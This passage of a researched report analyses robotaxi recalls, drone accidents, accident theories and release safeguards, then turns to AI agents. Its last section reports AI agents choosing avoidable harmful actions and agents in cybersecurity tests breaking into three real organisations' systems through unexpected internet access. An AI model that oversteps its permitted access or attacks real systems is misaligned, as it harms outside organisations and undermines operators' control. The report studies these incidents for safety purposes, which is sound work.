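Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

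School districts counted more violations, with 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a lawyer for the Austin district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

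That explanation does not cover what happened later. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, on 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the repaired software had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened. If NHTSA had counted 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it, the rate would have fallen from five a month to about 1.3. The real total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an anonymous blog that quotes the agency's filing. The blog also reports Waymo's statement that its cars have had no citations since March. But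 Waymo had presented the update as a remedy, so very few incidents should have followed it.

The later incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA says it will try to determine. On 12 January 2026, for example, a stopped car drove past a bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route.

### Closed freeway lanes

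Waymo's next large problem was road construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that were on the road authorities' schedules. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced what it called "operational mitigations". Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

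Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

After this, eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

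California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Waymo told regulators that none of the autumn events had led to a collision or injury. At the end of November, its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

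After the June recall, Koopman criticised Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for continuing to operate after quick fixes failed, first for school buses and floods and then for freeways. The autumn events strengthen that criticism. In Waymo's defence, the April measures responded to planned closures in Phoenix, and a car that drives between cones in California may have a different fault.

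Koopman also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made Waymo's faults harder to repair. He gives no evidence that it has, but there is a plausible reason why it might. Pony.ai's engineers could rewrite the lines of code behind their false alarm in one evening. A learned model has no such lines, so engineers usually retrain it on more examples, which makes an error rarer without ruling it out. Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 lane closures a month and its model misjudges one in 1,000. If retraining cut the error rate tenfold, incursions into closed lanes would fall from 20 a month to two, and the news would still report those two. Waymo has not said whether its fixes involved retraining.

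### Smoke, floods and a hidden police officer

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars in July 2026. On 20 June, an empty car had encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The car then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders blocked two of the three through lanes with traffic cones, Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox found no other event of this kind. It said the software update enhanced an "existing capability" to detect smoke, which suggests the old software could recognise some smoke but missed or misjudged this cloud.

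In Waymo's flood recall of May 2026, by contrast, the software did detect the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo does not say whether the decision to continue came from a learned planner or from a rule that programmers had written. As an interim operational remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep 3,791 cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

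The second recall of November 2026 followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when its view of the officer was temporarily blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember the officer's last signal and wait. The car's software may have lost track of the officer, or separate code may have discarded the instruction, much as Uber's code erased a pedestrian's past positions in Tempe.

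Zoox had also recalled software at least four times in 2025. One recall, filed on 1 May, covered 270 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). The summary in *Recall 25E029000* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurate prediction" about vehicles that approach slowly from the side and stop. Another recall followed a crash in San Francisco on 8 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox car and fell beside it, after which the car began to move. A recall in December concerned a car that had made a wide right turn partly into the opposing lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

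### Nine recalls sorted by cause

The table applies the test of cause to these nine recalls. It omits some recalls from the period, such as Zoox's March 2025 recall over unexpected hard braking, and covers only two companies, both robotaxi operators.

| Recall | What the car did | Classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, May 2025 | Mispredicted a slow vehicle approaching from the side | Model failure | Some of the prediction may be ordinary code |
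| Zoox, 2025 | Began to move beside a fallen e-scooter rider | Uncertain | The software may have lost the rider, or a rule may have let the car go |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Model failure, possibly with a software-process failure | Release tests are not public |
| Zoox, December 2025 | Turned partly into the opposing lane | Uncertain | The path may have come from a learned model or ordinary code |
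| Waymo, May 2026 | Detected flood water and drove in | Uncertain | It is unknown what decided that slowing was enough |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Model failure, with an operations failure for the planned closures | Some cars may have recognised the zone and entered anyway |
| Zoox, July 2026 | Failed to respond properly to heavy smoke | Model failure | One event only |
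| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Model failure | No final remedy that might reveal the cause |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Mishandled directions from an officer who was briefly hidden | Uncertain | Recognition or stored instructions may have failed |

Learned models caused five of the nine cases, and the cause of the other four is uncertain. None is clearly a failure of operations or software process alone. This strongly supports the view that misjudging the road remains a central problem for robotaxis.

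Classifying the five failures as model failures rests partly on the assumption that recognition and prediction in these cars are learned, which is not stated in the filings. Waymo left the "description of the cause" field blank in its reports on school buses, floods and the spring freeway events. In the freeway report, it wrote that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car detected the cones but treated a slow lorry as the greater danger, its recognition worked. The error was then in how the software weighed the two hazards, which might depend on a number that a programmer chose.

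NHTSA's labels are too broad to distinguish between kinds of software fault. *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (NHTSA, 2026), a letter to Zoox, classifies the fault under "software" for automated driving. NHTSA's letter to Waymo about construction zones (2026) uses the same label, which would cover both a rounding error in a self-check and a neural network that overlooks smoke.

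Recalls are also biased towards faults in the driving software, because an operations failure may not count as a vehicle defect. A list of recalls could therefore look like this table even if operations failures were common. Pony.ai's 2022 recall shows that faults in ordinary code can appear in such filings, and adding it to the table would make one recall in ten a clear software-process failure.

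### Older counts of bugs and disengagements

Researchers have counted causes in larger samples, but none of these samples consists of accidents. In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements, moments when a test car's automation gives up control or the safety driver takes over. Companies had reported them to California's DMV, and the cars had driven about 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017. The researchers attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for recognition and decision-making.

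That figure describes test cars from when their software failed every few hundred miles. It also relies on the companies' own explanations for the disengagements. Disengagements are often precautions, so a model that frequently triggers them over harmless uncertainty would account for most of the count without having caused an accident.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of bugs that looked at repairs to the code. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, into 13 root causes. The bugs were in components ranging from recognition to control. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven systems built with the Robot Operating System (ROS). They found that a robot failure often involves several communicating components, even when programmers can repair it in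 a single file.

Studies like these are likely to undercount faults in learned models. If a network misreads a traffic cone, engineers may retrain it and replace a file of numbers without ever recording a bug in the code. Banerjee's count tends to undercount coding errors instead, because nobody disengages a car over an error that has not yet affected its driving. Both kinds of study can be right about their own samples, but neither estimates what causes accidents.

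Seegers and colleagues also provide newer evidence of how hard it is to name a cause. They had a group of AI agents propose explanations for 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each incident had a full recording, the source code and a known repair. In 10 cases, at least one of the agents' three best explanations pointed to the faulty file. Two human experts then compared the explanations with the known repair. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four.

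The sample is small, and the experts were judging the agents' explanations rather than writing their own. Still, they often disagreed about whether an explanation was right, even though they knew what the engineers had repaired. A four-page recall form contains much less information, so a second reader of the nine filings might well put one or two cases in a different group.

### Why the samples are biased

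Failure rates cannot be calculated from the data the companies have published. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026, but Waymo has not published how many closures they met. The failure rate would be about one in 18 if they met 200 closures, or about one in 1,800 if they met 20,000. Waymo has also not published how many school buses its cars passed correctly. Rates for operations failures cannot be calculated either, because nobody outside the companies knows how many remote answers, file uploads or rooftop scans went well.

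Recalls cannot be used to count events, because a single recall may follow one event or many. Zoox recalled its fleet after a single encounter with smoke, in which the car hit nothing. Waymo's June recall came after 13 events.

Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. TuSimple blamed its crew, which made its software look better. A company that attributes an incident to a remote worker can retrain that worker and may avoid a recall, which would encourage companies to attribute more incidents to operations. But blaming the driving software can also be convenient, because the company can send out an update, declare the problem solved and keep details of its staffing and procedures private.

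Regulators sometimes have to press a company to file a recall. Before Waymo recalled its cars over school buses, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned to file a recall for its fix. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November and decided on the recall on 2 December. It is unclear whether her question affected the decision. Koopman notes that the recalls over school buses, floods and freeways all came after prominent news stories, but accepts that this does not prove the stories caused them.

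Publicity also affects which faults anyone investigates. NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry because of one media report, although the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week. That same month, Waymo's engineers were studying a rise in such incidents. Most of the 25 public violations came from the Austin school district, which kept its own records, so a city whose schools kept none would appear to have had no problem.

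TuSimple's old steering command became public because somebody leaked an internal report, and the wrong settings in Orlando became public because a child was badly hurt and the NTSB examined the drones' memory cards. These cases show that operations failures happen and can be serious, but neither they nor Waymo's recalls for model failures show how often each kind of failure occurs. Robotaxis probably have more model failures than light-show drones, which follow stored paths, so any single figure for the share of accidents caused by driving software would depend mostly on which machines were in the sample.

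### Beside the crash record

Total crash rates don't distinguish between causes, but they put an upper limit on the harm from all causes combined. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). According to Rivers, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

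Waymo's cars had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those 18 include crashes that began with a learned model's misjudgement, a bug or a remote worker's mistake, as well as crashes that another driver caused. Even if learned models had caused all 18, they would have caused far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

Waymo made the comparison and chose the human benchmark, and the comparison provides little evidence about smaller companies. Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes up to March 2026, for example, are too few to calculate a reliable injury rate. Eight of those crashes were collisions with stationary objects, and the software was apparently driving in six of them.

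The school bus fault and the autumn freeway events don't count in these statistics because they led to no reported collisions, though the cars might have hit pupils or road workers. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. That crash does count, but it is still under investigation, and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has said whether the software, the company's operations or the circumstances were to blame.

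## What the accidents share and which safeguards would have helped

The public record allows a comparison of eleven accidents and stoppages, though for Wuhan it is thin.

| Case | What was wrong or out of date | Who or what could have noticed | Missing check | Harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Label and predicted path of a pedestrian | Safety driver | Independent emergency braking, driver monitoring | One death | Strong: final NTSB report |
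| Pony.ai, Fremont, 2021 | False alarm about the car's position | Engineers, by forcing the self-check to fail on a track | Tolerance in the comparison, controlled stop | Damaged car and sign | Medium: company's account only |
| TuSimple, near Tucson, 2022 | Old steering command | Steering software, from a time stamp | Interlock, expiry limit | Minor damage | Medium: company filing and a leaked report |
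| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Location of the impact, map label | Remote workers, given a few seconds | Human approval before moving after a collision | Woman run over and dragged | Detailed, but from the company's own lawyers and consultants |
| Amazon, Pendleton, 2024 | Altitude reading | A second type of sensor | Independent evidence of landing | Two drones destroyed | Strong on the update, disputed on rain |
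| Sky Elements, Orlando, 2024 | Show centre, heading and fence | A second person with measured coordinates | Comparison of settings with the ground | Child needed heart surgery | Strong on the centre, weak on the missing file |
| Amazon, Tolleson, 2025 | Rooftop scan almost three hours old | Staff watching the first drone's data | Fresh scan, halt after lost contact | Two drones burned, one person treated for smoke | Strong on times, no official cause |
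| Tesla remote drivers, 2025–26 | Remote driver's judgement of the space around the car | The car's own sensors | Collision check on remote commands | One minor injury | Medium: company reports |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Staffing plan from a smaller fleet | Managers watching the queue | Overload plan | Delayed ambulance and fire crews | Strong on the stops, weak on staffing |
| Waymo, Austin, 2026 | Remote worker's answer about a school bus | A second worker | Second confirmation before passing | None | Medium: preliminary NTSB report |
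| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Unknown, probably a lost connection | Unknown | Probably a way to pull over without a connection | Stranded passengers, rear-end collisions in one account | Weak: no published findings |

In most of these cases, a machine acted on information about itself or its surroundings that nobody had confirmed at the time. TuSimple's steering command and Amazon's rooftop scan were out of date, while the show centre in Orlando and the altitude at Pendleton were wrong from the start.

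*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, described this pattern long before any of these accidents. Leveson argued that every controller, human or automated, works from a model of the process it controls, and that accidents most often happen when the model no longer matches the real state of the process. One of her examples is software that raised a plane's landing gear while the plane was on the ground.

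Some of the cases don't fit this pattern well. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting for confirmation. The car in Austin asked for confirmation but got a wrong answer. Tesla's remote drivers misjudged what they saw on live video. In Tempe, Uber's software reassessed the pedestrian repeatedly, so another check by the same software would probably not have saved her. The cause in Wuhan is unknown.

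The pattern of acting on unconfirmed information is also broad enough to fit almost any accident, including one where a neural network misses a traffic cone. It is more useful as a reminder for engineers to ask when anyone last checked a value and what they checked it against.

### Checks before a machine acts

The code for an interlock can be short. Most of the difficulty is in choosing when it should block operation and accepting that it will sometimes block a working machine because a sensor is broken.

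An interlock can be dangerous if its condition is wrong. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw. Its software was designed to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, while the plane was in the air. The tyres skimmed over water on the runway, so the software treated the plane as still flying and blocked the reversers when the pilots needed them. A manual override would help here, but it would also let a hurried crew skip the check.

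A read-back confirms that a machine holds the right file, usually with a checksum, a short number calculated from every byte of the file. Each drone in a show would calculate the checksum of the file in its memory and send it to the ground station, which would compare it with the checksum of the final version. With a 32-bit checksum, a corrupted or outdated file has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching by accident. If the NTSB's preliminary report is right that nobody sent the Orlando drones the file with their final flight paths, a read-back would have revealed this before launch. Each drone would have to send a few extra bytes, and any mismatch would delay the show.

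The drone has to calculate the number from what it has stored, because a record of what the laptop sent doesn't show what the drone received. Leveson writes that in several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a signal indicated to operators that a valve had moved as commanded, when it showed only that power had reached the valve.

A checksum also cannot reveal a mistake in the original file, such as Orlando's wrong show centre. The United States lost a Milstar military satellite because the software load tape for its rocket contained wrong values. Nobody had tested the software with that tape, because everyone assumed someone else was doing it. A perfect copy of the tape would still have passed a read-back. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorted 772 real configuration problems into four groups of causes, one of which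 is misunderstanding what a setting means. A checksum cannot detect that either, and a crew that sees 500 matching drones on a screen might even skip the measurement that would reveal a wrong centre.

Amazon's drones at Pendleton and NASA's Mars Polar Lander both needed independent evidence of a landing before they cut their motors. NASA lost the lander because its software treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown.

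A second sensor adds weight and parts, and it requires a rule for what to do when the two sensors disagree. That rule can itself cause failures. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that an error in one would not crash the aircraft. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, which was more complex than the control software itself.

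*Beyond Normal Accidents* therefore recommends removing a hazard or simplifying the design where possible, instead of duplicating parts. For example, cables can have differently shaped plugs so that a technician can't connect the wrong pair. Similarly, a drone-show company could have the ground station calculate the show's centre from the drones' measured positions, so that the pilot doesn't have to enter it.

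### Limiting how far a fault spreads

In a staged release, engineers install a new version on a few machines first and install it on more only if those stay healthy. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook's owner does this. A change usually goes first to a trial system that receives copies of real traffic, then to a small share of the live machines, then to more.

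At each step, a program compares measures such as crashes and error rates on the updated machines with those on machines still running the old version. This helps distinguish errors caused by the update from those with other causes, such as errors that may rise every evening because more people are online. If the updated group is worse by more than a set limit, most of Meta's release systems roll back automatically to the previous version, and the rest pause and call an engineer.

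Release checks cause delays and false alarms. A false alarm holds up the release and others queued behind it, and engineers start to ignore a check that often gives false alarms. KL and colleagues consider such a check worse than none. Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

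A staged release can miss rare faults. Waymo knew of 12 citations for passing school buses in just under eight weeks, from a fleet of about 3,000 cars. At that rate, a trial group of 30 cars given the faulty release first would have taken more than a year, on average, to receive one citation. Waymo's own monitoring might have caught a violation sooner than the police did, but not soon enough to make a trial of a week or two reliable. Meta's engineers can switch off a check for the smallest groups because groups that small can miss rare faults.

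Releasing an update in stages can also do harm when the update fixes a dangerous fault. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus fix across the fleet, and a slower release would have left more cars with the fault for longer.

Automatically halting launches after the first drone was lost could have kept Amazon's second drone on the ground in Tolleson. The crane operator had already stopped work and was assessing the first strike when the second drone hit, according to NTSB Reports. If a site makes 200 flights a day and loses contact without harm on one flight in 1,000, a ten-minute halt each time would interrupt deliveries about once every five days.

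The halt should apply only to machines that have not yet set out, because freezing one in the middle of a task can cause an accident. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told to make the computer leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm after any fault. A warning about low oil in a gearbox arrived just after the computer had added a catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer held the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every part had worked as specified. Pony.ai's shutdown was a similar mistake, since it was designed without regard to what the car was doing at the time.

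An overload plan is the equivalent safeguard for a shortage of people. The company decides in advance the queue length at which it will stop taking bookings, which requests its workers will answer first, and who can give the order. It then rehearses the plan with the staff who would be on duty.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes research on aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants with unusually few accidents. Their staff continually rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. In an emergency, control passes from senior managers to the experts on the spot. A robotaxi company could similarly let the supervisor of its remote workers suspend bookings without asking an executive.

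Rehearsals take staff time, and a plan needs spare workers to carry it out. A threshold set too low would strand riders during a minor power cut. A drill with real cars could itself block a street, so starting with simulated requests is sensible. A drill would probably also have shown Cruise that its written crisis plan took too much manual work to follow, which the team otherwise found out on the night of the accident, when it had to abandon the plan.

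### Evidence from outages at computing services

Nobody has published a comparison of robotaxi or drone fleets with and without these safeguards. The closest thing to a test is Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, in which independent braking usually avoided hitting the pedestrian. Much of what is known about faulty updates and settings comes from large computing services, which have far more failures to count.

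Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of outages and new settings another 31%, while hardware triggered 2%.

Studies based on public reports also find that many failures began with a change, but their data have large gaps. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services, 355 of which had no known cause, according to the blog post *Paper Review* (2016). The most common known causes were upgrades, network faults and bugs, followed by settings and overload.

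*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined a year of outage reports from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall, and by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions, but about 46% of the reports gave no cause. The study also found that web and cloud services fail more often on weekdays than at weekends. It suggests that new releases may be the cause, since hardware wear does not depend on the day of the week.

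These figures show that changes deserve close checking. They don't measure how well the checks work, because a fault that a check stops never becomes an outage. KL and colleagues write that Meta's system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year, but they give no figure and had no comparison group without the checks. They also cite the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, as an example of inadequate validation during a release.

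The evidence that rollback helps after something has gone wrong is more direct. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that rollback was the remedy in 15.2% of incidents (8.9% for code and 6.3% for settings).

This evidence applies only partly to vehicles and drones. After a bad update to a web server, users may see an error page for a few minutes until the old version is restored, but rollback could not have helped Amazon's drones at Pendleton once their motors had stopped in mid-air. Replays and checks before departure therefore matter more for vehicles and drones than fast rollback, though rollback still protects the rest of the fleet.

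### Two explanations of the Orlando accident

Reason's and Leveson's theories of accidents are both widely known, and they lead to different repairs.

Reason describes a hazardous system as having several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, which he compares to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. When an error gets through one layer, another usually stops it. An accident happens only when the holes in many layers briefly line up.

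The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and usually have short-lived effects. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, time pressure and untrustworthy alarms, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers. They can be present for years before they contribute to an accident. Reason puts more effort into latent conditions because a company can find and correct them before an accident, but the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

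Leveson calls her model STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a set of constraints that controllers must enforce, such as "water must be flowing before the catalyst enters the reactor". A controller gives commands, receives feedback about the results and updates its model of the process. A constraint can fail because the controller gives a wrong command, because the machine carries out a command badly, or because feedback is missing or misleading. An accident can therefore happen without any broken part, as in the English reactor. Companies and regulators are controllers too, each setting limits for the level below.

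In Reason's terms, the active failure in Orlando would be the pilot misplacing the show centre. The latent conditions would include the few minutes left before showtime, the lack of independent verification and a display that was green when the data was wrong. The preflight checks, the display and the fence all had weaknesses on the same evening. The natural remedy is to strengthen these layers with more preparation time, a second pilot and a larger safety area. Sky Elements' own proposals were mostly of this kind.

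A STAMP analysis would start with a constraint, for example that no drone may take off unless its path begins directly above it. The analyst would then ask what enforced this constraint and with what information. The pilot relied on the ground station, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the station compared the show's centre with the drones' real positions. A second pilot looking at the same screen would have lacked the same information. The fix under STAMP would be to add the missing feedback, by having the ground station measure the distance from each drone to the start of its path and block the launch if any distance is too large.

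The analysis would then move up to the company, which had changed its standard fence setting without making sure the pilot's laptop was updated to match. Leveson lists this as a common source of accidents, where one part of a system changes but another part that depends on it does not.

The theories overlap. Reason lists untrustworthy indicators among his latent conditions, so a careful reader of his work would also question the green lights. But thinking of safeguards as layers makes it tempting to add another without asking whether it shares a weakness with the existing ones. Leveson makes this criticism of layered defences in general in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She writes that poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined many protections at once at the Bhopal chemical plant in India. For Orlando, her approach gives the better first repair,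 because it would work even if both pilots were tired and short of time.

STAMP's record is less certain than that example suggests. Leveson's 2004 paper tested it informally on accidents that she and her colleagues had chosen, and in 2026 she wrote that scientific comparisons with older tools were only beginning. The assumptions in any such model shape what an analysis finds, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns, so an investigator who looks for missing feedback will probably find some.

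### Is "human error" an explanation?

In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including that the pilot did not check the effect of the entry, that the chart and the computer used different names for the same beacon, and that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicates. Each fully explains the mistake on its own, so an airline that stopped at the first would retrain its pilots and keep using the confusing charts.

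Leveson argues that the "root cause" investigators choose depends on where they stop looking, and that those seeking someone to blame tend to stop once they find a suitable person. She also says that people at work almost never follow written procedures exactly, because they are under pressure to save time. Investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule after an accident, so she is not surprised that operator error gets the blame for 70–80% of accidents.

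Reason notes that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and suits managers, since it separates the mistake from the institution. But people who expect punishment stop reporting errors and near misses, so the company loses those warnings. The phrase "human error" can also explain very little. TuSimple blamed human error, but its main fix was a software change.

Individual responsibility still matters, and Reason does not deny it. He cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, so about one in ten were not. He recommends a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. Without such a line, staff would have less reason to follow the many rules that no interlock can enforce. Courts also still have to assign blame, and Leveson accepts that STAMP will probably be of little use in lawsuits because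 it does not blame a particular person or group.

A remote worker who misreads an ambiguous question about a school bus seems clearly blameless, unlike Uber's safety driver, who watched a television show despite a ban on phones. The same distinction should apply to managers, since latent conditions result mostly from their decisions. Reason observed that the same circumstances produce similar errors in different people, so a simple check is to ask whether colleagues were doing the same thing. At Uber, occasional reviews had already caught other drivers breaking the phone rule. The driver in Tempe was still responsible for watching the road, but replacing her would have left the company with the same problem.

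## Whether AI agents fail in the same ways

An AI agent is a language model given tools and permissions to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program or filling in web forms. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company blamed the test set-up more than the models, much as TuSimple had blamed its crew. Six weeks later, after experimenting on recordings of the incidents, Anthropic withdrew that explanation.

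AI agent incidents involve many of the faults that caused the vehicle and drone accidents, including wrong settings, missing checks and slow detection. But in most of the well-documented agent incidents, the model also chose a harmful action it could have avoided.

### The parts of an agent

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of a typical agent, including its goals, memory, permissions and audit logs. The table groups them into seven parts and gives an invented fault for each.

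| Part | What it does | Example of a fault | Rough counterpart in a vehicle or drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text so far and chooses the next step | Misreads a request | Learned recognition and planning |
| Instructions | Set the task and its limits | Someone forgets to state a limit | Flight file, settings |
| Memory | Keeps notes and summaries of earlier steps | A summary drops a warning | Stored map |
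| Tools | Search, run code or send forms | A search returns last week's data | Sensors and steering |
| Permissions | Decide what the tools can reach | A test password opens a live database | Geofence |
| Serving software | Runs the model and delivers its output | An update corrupts the output | Control software |
| Human approvers | Accept or reject risky steps | Someone approves out of habit | Remote assistants |

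Suppose a shop asks an agent to delete the test accounts from its customer database. A tool supplies a list of accounts, the model picks out the test accounts, and a manager approves the deletion. If the list is a week old and one of the accounts picked now belongs to a customer, the agent deletes that customer's account. The list is out of date, like Amazon's rooftop scan in Tolleson, and the manager may have made the same kind of mistake as the remote worker in Austin who wrongly answered "No".

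### Two questions instead of one

The test of cause, which is to suppose that the learned model had perfect judgement, works fairly well for a car because people and ordinary code make many of the decisions. In an agent, the model also chooses the actions. A perfect model would have noticed that the list was old and asked for a new one, and it would have refused to use a password that gave more access than the task required. Applied strictly, the test therefore makes the model the cause of nearly everything that happens after someone gives it bad instructions or excessive permissions.

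Asking two questions about each incident is more informative. Would perfect judgement have prevented the harm, given what the agent knew or could easily have found out? Would correct instructions, permissions and software have prevented it with the same model? If both answers are yes, the incident belongs in both groups, as the Tempe crash does.

### Three faults in the serving software

The clearest process failure was in August and September 2025, when many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone".

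From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August engineers changed how the system spread requests across servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

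On 25 August a wrong setting on one type of server began to corrupt the output of several models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the output included odd characters and broken code.

The last fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the serving software then chooses among the most likely. The compiler bug disrupted this choice for the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Suppose a model writing code gives a closing bracket a probability of 90% and a comma 2%. If the software loses the bracket, it may write the comma instead, and the program won't run even though the model calculated the probabilities correctly.

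Correct serving software would have prevented all three, and better judgement by the model would not have helped. They resemble the Pony.ai crash, in which ordinary code corrupted a correct position.

Four weeks passed between the first misrouted requests and the first fixes on 2 September. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults internally. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to trace to a cause. The company added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models as late as 12 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). A drone crash is obvious, but a slightly worse answer looks like an ordinary bad one, and an agent working unattended might act on it.

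### The break-ins that Anthropic explained twice

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But Claude did have internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

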